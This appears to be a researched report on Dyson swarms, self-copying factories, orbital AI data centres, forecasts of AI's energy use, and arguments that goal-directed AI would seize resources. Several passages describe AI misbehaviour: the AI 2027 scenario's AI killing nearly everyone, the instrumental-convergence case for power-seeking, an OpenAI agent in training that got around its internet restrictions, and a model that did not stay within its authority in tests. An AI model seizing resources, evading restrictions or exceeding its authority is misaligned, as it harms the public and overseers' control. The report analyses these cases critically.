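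2. A tenth of the energy goes into throwing material off the planet, at about 9 million joules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing the material, or is lost.
3. Half of the material turns out to be suitable for collectors.
4. Factories take five years to turn it into collectors and put them in orbit.
5. The collectors beam a third of the energy they receive back to Mercury, where it speeds up the mining.

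On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass would leave in the last four years.

A simpler calculation comes close to this figure. The first panels supply 3 billion watts, and a tenth of that lifts 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of this material makes about 670 square kilometres of collectors, so each cycle multiplies the collecting area roughly 670-fold. A complete swarm has an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which takes

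ln(4.2 × 10¹⁶) / ln(670) = 5.9 cycles,

or about 29 years. Each collector would repay the energy spent on it in under three days, so the five-year delay does most to set the pace.

### Less favourable assumptions

The table repeats the simpler calculation with worse assumptions.

| Assumptions | Growth per cycle | Time to the 1% threshold | Time to a complete swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 670-fold | 10 years | 29 years |
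| A tenth as much energy for lifting | 68-fold | 15 years | 45 years |
| Cycles of 50 years | 6,700-fold | 73 years | 217 years |
| Both | 670-fold | 99 years | 294 years |

Making the cycle ten times as long makes the project about seven times as long, because each set of collectors has more time to power the mines before the next set arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg are therefore right that the details hardly matter on a cosmic scale, though they matter a great deal to whether the project could be completed within a lifetime.

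The calculation also leaves out machinery, counting only energy and time. Mines, launchers and factories would have to grow as fast as the collectors, doubling about every six months for three decades. This rate is within Binder's most optimistic range for industry on Earth, four to eight months. If the machinery doubled every 2.3 years, as in one of his slower estimates, the 55 doublings would take 127 years.

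Heat could cause a much longer delay. Taking Mercury apart requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules just to overcome its gravity. If the launchers turned a tenth as much energy into heat, and the planet's surface could be no hotter than 1,000 kelvin, radiating that heat away would take over 1,300 years. The launchers might avoid this by sending the heat away with the rock. Thinner collectors would also help because they need less material, and Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. If 1 per cent of Mercury were enough, the surface could radiate the heat in about 20 years.

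*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes a different plan, in which the satellites are simple mirrors and the complicated equipment stays on Mars, on Earth or in Earth orbit. Construction would take about fifty years, and the project would mostly supply itself after the first decade or so. The paper's conclusion that only commitment and will are missing is too optimistic, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself.

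### Closure

Closure is the share of a factory's own parts that it can make, usually measured by mass. A factory with 100 per cent closure needs only raw materials and energy to build another.

In 1980 a NASA study designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne seed and build a copy of itself in about a year from lunar soil and sunlight. The engineers thought the factory could produce 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed. The rest, which they called "vitamin" parts, would come from Earth, including electronics, bearings and precision instruments. NASA never built the factory.

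If c is the closure, each tonne of imports is enough for

1 / (1 − c)

tonnes of factory. That is 10 tonnes at 90 per cent closure, 25 at 96 per cent and 1,000 at 99.9 per cent. The California-sized set of collectors would weigh about 1.6 billion tonnes in Armstrong and Sandberg's design. If 4 per cent of that had to come from the Earth, rockets would have to deliver 63 million tonnes. Imports would also have to double whenever the factory did, so a nearly closed factory could not grow faster for long than its supplies from home.

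Also in 1980, Robert Freitas designed a probe that could copy itself at its destination. The self-copying part weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to make a copy, mainly because it collected fusion fuel slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tonnes as an upper limit and assume a 30-gram replicator instead, partly because an acorn of about a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. With 30-gram replicators, a swarm would collect enough energy to launch all the probes in six hours or less, compared with between 750 and 11,400 years with 500-tonne replicators.

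*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) proposes a larger factory on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, with its own power station, mines, workshops and transport all growing together. After about 50 doublings, it would produce 3 × 10²⁴ watts, a little under 1 per cent of the Sun's output. That would take about 50 years if the factory doubled every year, or about 500 if it doubled every ten years.

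Present machines are far from closure. Some 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts, but not their motors or electronics. FANUC's robots assemble other robots from parts that many other factories make. The world economy makes all its own equipment, but needs thousands of industries and billions of workers to do it.

Chips are the hardest part because making them takes extremely pure materials, hundreds of steps and some of the most complicated machines in the world. Those machines also contain chips, as do the machines that make their parts. A small factory on the Moon might make cruder chips that could control a motor but not run advanced AI.

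Chips are light enough that the Earth could easily supply them to the first factories in space. The bare silicon in enough H100 processors to use a gigawatt weighs only about two tonnes. A swarm that used all its power for computing would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ tonnes of the same silicon, so it would have to make its own chips.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI chips on solar-powered satellites and send only data to the ground. These projects are the nearest real test of whether large-scale computing can work in space, where operators have to deal with heat, radiation and broken equipment that is hard to reach. They do not test closure, since people on Earth build every satellite. The table separates what companies had launched by late November 2026 from what they had planned.

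| Company | AI hardware in orbit | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | One Nvidia H100 chip, launched in November 2025 | Up to 88,000 satellites |
| Google | Four of its own chips, launched on 1 October 2026 | Two more satellites in 2027, and later clusters of 81 |
| SpaceX | None reported | Up to 1 million satellites, the first in late 2027 |
| Blue Origin | None reported | 51,600 satellites |

Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that Starcloud trained a small AI model on its chip. Google announced its research programme, Project Suncatcher, in the same month. The project's leader, Beals (2025), wrote in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* that a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on the ground.

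Google's prototype satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and has roughly the computing power of one server. Its chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time before they need to cool (WXXI News, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, 2026). Before the launch, Google exposed its chips to as much radiation as they would receive in five years in orbit, and restarting them usually cleared the resulting errors. On 30 October, Beals announced the satellite's first AI response (*We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, 2026). In November, Google also booked a Blue Origin rocket for later satellites (Jewett, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026).

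SpaceX's plan is far larger. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) gives the target in SpaceX's filing as 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year. *Green light for Starmind* reports that American regulators approved the million satellites on 25 November 2026, and that humanity has launched only about 28,000 satellites since 1957. The approval does not show that the company can build or afford them. If each had 100 kilowatts of power, like SpaceX's newest communications satellites, the million together would have 100 gigawatts. That is half a per cent of the energy humanity uses, and less than a ten-thousandth of the 1 per cent threshold.

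### Radiators for one gigawatt

With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can lose it only as radiation. A perfect radiator at temperature T emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin this is 459 watts, so a gigawatt needs

10⁹ / 459 = 2.2 million square metres,

or 2.2 square kilometres. A flat panel that radiated from both sides would need half that area. Real surfaces emit a little less, and they also absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth.

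*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a detailed study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that a data centre in orbit would need 2.5 square kilometres of radiators and 5.6 square kilometres of solar panels per gigawatt. Removing heat is therefore no more of a barrier in principle than supplying power, but radiators are heavy. Running them at 350 kelvin instead of 300 would almost halve their area.

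*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by putting the chips between the solar cells and the radiator in a single panel. Each square metre would supply up to 370 watts. If both sides radiated well, a panel in full sunlight would settle at about 330 kelvin (57°C), which ordinary chips can tolerate. Nobody has flown a large panel of this kind.

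### Launch and replacement costs

Estimates of launch costs differ because people disagree about the weight of the satellites and the price per kilogram. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses a claim by Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, that one gigawatt would take 10,000 tonnes of satellites. Turyshev's figures imply 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates that SpaceX's launch costs are about $1,000 per kilogram (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts current prices at $1,500 to $2,900.

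| Launch cost per kilogram | One gigawatt at Musk's weight | One gigawatt at Turyshev's weight |
|---|---|---|
| $200, Google's target | $2 billion | $7–12 billion |
| $1,000, ARK Invest's estimate | $10 billion | $34–59 billion |
| $1,500–2,900, current prices | $15–29 billion | $51–171 billion |

Turyshev compares these costs with the infrastructure for a data centre on the ground, which he puts at $10–40 billion per gigawatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital data centre could match this only if building and launching the satellites together cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. SpaceX's public price per kilogram for a dedicated Falcon 9 launch is 3.4 to 13.5 times as high, and that excludes the cost of building the satellites.

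Google's paper on the design, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), reaches a more favourable conclusion. By its estimate, at a launch price of $200 per kilogram, the yearly cost of launching a power supply would be about the same as what data centres on the ground pay for power. If rockets carried less cargo than hoped, the price might be $300 by the mid-2030s, which the paper still describes as competitive. Turyshev's comparison is more complete because it also includes the cost of building the satellites.

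Satellites also need replacing. SpaceX's communications satellites last about five years. If its AI satellites lasted as long, keeping a million in orbit would take 200,000 new ones a year. SpaceX's Starship rocket can carry at most 60 of the newest communications satellites. If it carried 60 AI satellites at a time, replacing them would take about nine launches a day. Turyshev assumes that operators would replace failed satellites instead of sending crews to repair them. A five-year life is less wasteful for AI chips than for most equipment, because newer chips soon do much more with the same power. However, operators can install new chips in a data centre on the ground and keep its building and power supply, while replacing an orbital data centre means losing its solar panels and radiators too.

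### Light delay

The speed of light would limit communication even with better rockets and cheaper satellites. Light takes 6.4 minutes to cross a swarm as wide as Mercury's orbit, and about eight hours to cross the orbit of Neptune. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, 6.4 minutes would seem like 12 years.

Packing the computers closer together would shorten the delay, but the group, like a single block of processors, can lose heat only through its outer surface. Computers using power P and radiating at temperature T therefore need a sphere with a radius of at least

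R = √(P / 4πσT⁴).

The table gives the minimum size at 300 kelvin.

| Power used for computing | Minimum radius | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 0.4 kilometres | 3 millionths of a second |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts (the 1% threshold) | 460 kilometres | 3 thousandths of a second |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts (a third of the Sun's output) | 150 million kilometres | 16 minutes |

Quadrupling the power at least doubles the delay. The last row of the table describes a system as large as the Earth's orbit. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance could reach about 630 kelvin, which is too hot for ordinary chips, so the computers would have to be further from the Sun than the collectors.

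This weakens the link between resources and intelligence. Davidson and colleagues estimate nine orders of magnitude for capturing all the Sun's energy, which would equal three GPT generations by the GPT rule of thumb. But the rule describes single models, whose chips exchange results after every update during training. If each exchange took 16 minutes, a million updates would take 31 years. Groups of chips can train separately for longer between exchanges, but no one has tested this with delays of minutes or at anything near this scale.

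The extra energy would be easier to use for separate minds. A swarm could run enormous numbers of them, each working on a different problem or experiment. This would help much more with problems that divide into independent parts than with those in which every step depends on the last. More efficient chips would help with both, because they do more computation with the same power and so don't lengthen the delay.

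An economy would cope with the delay better than a single mind. European merchants traded with Asia for centuries when letters took months to arrive. Cargo would take far longer than messages to travel between planets. Each region would need to manage its own factories and stock its own spare parts. Industrial output could then grow almost in proportion to the energy and materials available, even if no single mind could use them all.

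## Forecasts of AI's use of energy, materials and land

Almost all AI runs in data centres on the ground, and their electricity use is the best record of how fast AI's demand for physical resources is growing. This use is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A one-gigawatt power station produces one TWh in about six weeks.

### Electricity use so far

Data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy demand from AI*. In 2025 they used 17 per cent more, or 485 TWh, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Much of this was for email, video and other ordinary services. Data centres built mainly for AI used 155 TWh, about a third of the total (Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026)), but their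 electricity use grew by 50 per cent in a year.

These figures are estimates because companies publish little about their consumption. The Energy Institute and S&P Global put the 2025 total at 788 TWh. Their figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably accounts for 150 to 200 TWh of the difference. The remaining 100 to 150 TWh probably comes from different methods, since S&P Global starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it.

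In 2025 the IEA's central projection was that data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, and its 2026 update raised this to 950 TWh. In November 2026 the agency published a figure of 1,000 TWh, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). That would be only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

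The largest sites are growing much faster than the total. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the power needed by the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year since 2019. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts. At that rate, the largest would need about 950 megawatts by November 2026. The largest site that month, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). If the trend continues, the leading system in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, which Pilz and colleagues say is more than any existing industrial facility uses.

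Efficiency has improved even faster, with the energy needed for a given AI task recently falling at least tenfold a year. Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI reply would take less than 4 TWh a year. But people now give AI harder tasks. A typical ChatGPT question takes about 0.3 watt-hours, while an agent request that requires a long chain of reasoning takes around 50. So far, companies have used the savings to do more computing.

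AI's needs for land and metal are still small. A solar farm generates very roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so supplying 950 TWh a year would take about 11,000 square kilometres. That is the area of Jamaica and less than 0.01 per cent of the Earth's land. The IEA expects companies to add 120 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, as much as exists now (TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*). At the often-quoted industry figure of 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, this would take 3.2 million tonnes, or about seven weeks of the world's mine production. The power stations and transmission lines would need additional copper.

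### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1999 an article in *Forbes*, "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming", predicted that computers and the internet would use half of America's electricity within a decade. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, report that American data centres used almost 2 per cent of the country's electricity in 2008. The article also counted computers in homes and offices, but those could not have made up the difference.

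In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler predicted that data centres would use about 3,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, and nearly 8,000 TWh in the worst case. They assumed that electricity use would rise with internet traffic, partly offset by gains in efficiency. But data centres use most of their electricity to compute, and sending more video takes little extra computing. From 2010 to 2018, data centres' total electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent, as companies moved work from their own server rooms to large, efficient sites. By 2020, Andrae had cut his expected figure for 2030 to 974 TWh, close to the IEA's present projection.

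Kamiya and Coroamă conclude that the cautious forecasts were more accurate in both periods. However, some recent forecasts have been too low. The lowest projections for 2030 in their review were just over 200 TWh, and data centres already used more than twice that in 2025. Their own range of 600 to 800 TWh for 2030, based on the trend since 2018, also looks low, because growth would have to slow to about 10 per cent a year for use to stay within it. They allowed for faster growth with a second range of 1,100 to 1,400 TWh, which assumes AI pushes growth up to 20 per cent a year.

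They advise against any projection more than five years ahead. The IEA publishes figures for 2035, but they depend heavily on its assumptions. In its 2025 analysis, demand levels off at around 700 TWh if people adopt AI slowly and exceeds 1,700 TWh if they adopt it quickly and supplies keep up.

### Extending the growth

Even 1,700 TWh is tiny compared with what a transformed planet would use. The 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 equals an average of 55 gigawatts. Humanity's total energy use is about 350 times as large, or eight or nine doublings. The sunlight that the Earth absorbs is about two million times as large, or 21 doublings. The table shows how many years data centres would take to reach each level if their electricity use kept growing at a constant rate.

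| Growth rate | All human energy use | 1% of absorbed sunlight | All absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% a year, as in 2010–2018 | 840 | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| 14.4% a year, the IEA's projection for 2025–2030 | 44 | 74 | 108 |
| 17% a year, as in 2025 | 37 | 64 | 93 |
| One doubling a year | 8.5 | 14 | 21 |

None of these rows is a forecast. The first and third both use growth rates measured less than a decade apart, but their results differ by two thousand years. The result also depends on the starting point. Data centres built for AI would pass the 1 per cent threshold in 27 years if their 50 per cent growth continued.

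A constant rate is also unrealistic because data centres have so far grown mainly by taking a larger share of an existing supply. The world generated 31,800 TWh of electricity in 2025, 66 times what data centres used. The IEA expects total demand to grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026 and 3.8 per cent in 2027 (Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026)). If this trend and data centres' own growth both continued, data centres would need all the world's electricity in about 35 years, though other customers would object long before then. After that point, data centres could grow only as fast as the supply.

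The last row therefore requires the energy supply to double about once a year. Binder's estimates suggest that a fully automated industry might achieve this, but current electricity data don't show that such an industry is coming.

The IEA has also estimated AI's effect on energy use in the rest of the economy. By 2035, faster economic growth due to AI would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent. Known uses of AI could save about 3 per cent of final energy consumption, so the overall effect might be close to zero. These estimates assume that AI mainly helps with office and other service work, which uses little energy for each dollar earned. They would not apply to AI that built and ran factories by itself.

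### What AI executives predict

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the documentary *iHuman* (2019) it was "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres would cover the entire surface of the Earth. The reason he gave the journalist Cade Metz, who quotes him in *Genius Makers* (2021), was that a data centre running many AI systems much smarter than people would be so valuable that its owners would first ask it to build another one.

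This gives a motive to expand, but no reason to continue until the land ran out. The ten-thousandth such data centre might be worth far less than the first, unless the owners kept finding new uses for intelligence. Sutskever gave no date. In footage that the *Guardian* published in 2023, he predicted more specifically that the first data centres with human-level AI would use as much power as ten million homes. At the rate that Pilz and colleagues use for American households, this is about 12 gigawatts, or 12 times what the largest AI site has now.

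Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more tentative on Theo Von's podcast in July 2025. He guessed that data centres would cover a lot of the world over time, but said he did not know and that people might build them in space instead. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) gives the economic reasoning. If people made the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, and those robots could then run the whole supply chain, from mining to chip factories, they could build more robots and data centres much faster. This industrial explosion depends on robots that nobody has yet built.

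In *Abundant Intelligence*, a post from September 2025, Altman set the more concrete goal of building a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A year's output would use almost as much power as all data centres used on average in 2025. But at that constant rate, reaching the 1 per cent threshold would take 23,000 years. Even a programme this ambitious would have to keep increasing its output to transform a planet's resources.

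Elon Musk gave larger numbers in a post on X in November 2025. He expected rockets to add 100 gigawatts of orbiting AI computers a year, and factories on the Moon to add more than 100 terawatts a year eventually. At the second rate, the total would pass the 1 per cent threshold in about 12 years. He wanted to leave the Earth because, he said, easy sources of electricity were already hard to find. Grid connections are hard to get in some places, but the planet has plenty of unused sunlight. Musk and Altman both need investors to pay for such construction, which is a reason to give their optimism less weight.

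### The robot economy of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for a similar story in a detailed scenario of an intelligence explosion with two endings. In one ending, the United States and China race each other and let superintelligent AI direct robots in special economic zones exempt from ordinary regulations. By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and by 2035 it has launched trillions of tonnes of material into orbit around the Sun.

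The authors cite the conversion of American factories in the Second World War as a precedent for the speed of the early expansion. The comparison is less useful for later years, when robots would have to build new factories instead of converting old ones.

The ending in space requires very fast growth. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that a trillion tonnes of solar collectors would supply about 600 times the 1 per cent threshold. That supply is some 15 doublings above humanity's present energy use, so reaching it in the seven years from 2028 to 2035 would require a doubling every five or six months. Binder's most optimistic estimates of doubling times for existing technology on Earth are four to eight months, and they include no time for learning to build in space.

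In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. This is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, but the graded predictions concern AI software, investment and revenue. The robot economy in the forecast does not begin until 2028, so its predicted growth rate is still untested.

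### The argument from goals

Some researchers predict expansion from the goals of AI systems instead of from trends, using the argument from instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), pointing out that every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he listed acquiring resources among the steps that would serve a wide range of final goals. The full argument needs four premises:

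1. The AI system makes long-term plans to achieve goals in the world.
2. More energy and matter would help it to achieve those goals.
3. Its goals never count as fully achieved, and they give it no strong reason to leave resources alone.
4. It can obtain the resources at a cost below what they are worth to it.

Whether Premise 1 holds is partly a design choice. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that companies could get the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services, each of which does a limited task, such as designing a turbine, and then stops without pursuing further goals. The usual reply is that customers will pay for agents that manage whole projects without supervision. Customers already pay for agents that manage a software project for a day, but that is very different from pursuing a goal for years.

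*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives the mathematical case for premise 2. Suppose an agent must first choose between a path with one possible outcome and a path with three others. If its preferences among the four outcomes are random, its favourite lies on the second path three times out of four. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind, which show that keeping options open is the better choice for most goals, and money, energy and computers usually keep options open.

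Critics reply that real goals are not random, because developers train AI systems towards particular behaviour. A tendency among all possible goals may not hold for the few that training produces. Turner himself has since warned against applying the theorem to trained systems. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires. He found a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but not towards most of the other steps on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

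Giving the system a limited goal, such as making exactly a million paperclips, might not avoid premise 3. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system designed to be as certain as possible of having made a million could keep building better instruments to count them again. Telling it to stop at 95 per cent certainty would remove that incentive, but it could still choose an extravagant plan that reached 95 per cent. Developers would need to make the system prefer plans with small side effects. That preference is difficult to specify, though nobody has shown that it is impossible.

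Premise 4 depends on what else the system could do. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions that each contain resources. An agent that cared nothing about what happened in a region would still take its resources, unless taking them would use up more than they were worth elsewhere. Today seizing resources would be very difficult, because people own them and have courts and armies to defend them, and renting a computer is much easier than seizing one. That could change if AI systems came to run most industry and weapons.

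The argument is weak as a forecast because it gives no way to estimate how likely developers are to build a system that meets all four conditions. Expansion could also happen without such a system, because the owners of obedient systems may want to expand too.

### Grids, suppliers and neighbours

Data centre owners currently want to expand faster than they can. A company can have a data centre running within two or three years, but power lines and power stations usually take longer. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for grid connections, although this includes power stations and batteries as well as large customers. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can supply at their peak. Britain's 140 proposed schemes could need 50 gigawatts, five more than the country's peak demand, according to the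 Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). Companies will not build all of them, and some apply in several places for one project.

Parts are scarce too. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027. To avoid waiting for grid connections, American developers have planned 47 gigawatts of gas power stations next to their data centres (Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*). By early 2026 they had begun clearing land or building for only about a fifth of these projects. A site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses. Orders for gas turbines had already risen by 70 per cent in 2025. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to be supplying data centres by 2030.

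These shortages explain why the IEA barely changed its central projection for 2030 between 2025 and early 2026, although investment had far exceeded earlier plans. The shortages are much weaker evidence about later decades. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 in the last ten. The agency thinks data centre demand could exceed its projections after 2030, once suppliers have caught up.

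Local opposition may last longer, because data centres are concentrated near where people live. Of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. Residents worry about higher bills, pollution and jobs, and the IEA reports that more communities are resisting new projects.

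Governments have restricted data centres in several places. Singapore stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022, and Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting them around Dublin for several years. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to accept power cuts in an emergency. But restrictions in one place can move construction elsewhere. During and after Singapore's pause, developers built across the border in southern Malaysia, and the IEA now treats the two areas as a single regional hub. Limiting total growth would require many governments to agree, and competition gives each of them a reason to break the agreement.

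### Pauses by AI companies

AI companies also restrained themselves in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks during the summer and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

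In September, after an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

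These decisions show that companies will accept some delay when their own systems behave dangerously, but they are weak evidence that companies would hold back from using more land and energy. The pauses affected training, testing and releases, not the construction of data centres, and the two whose length is known lasted only weeks. A company that has already paid for its chips and power loses money while they sit idle, so the pressure to resume grows as the sites get larger.

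Limits on physical expansion would at least be easier to check than limits on software. A laboratory might hide a better training method, but not solar panels and factories covering an area the size of a country. The IEA tracks the construction of 93 large AI data centres by satellite. Their capacity had grown tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts by September 2026, and would be about 50 gigawatts if companies finished them all.
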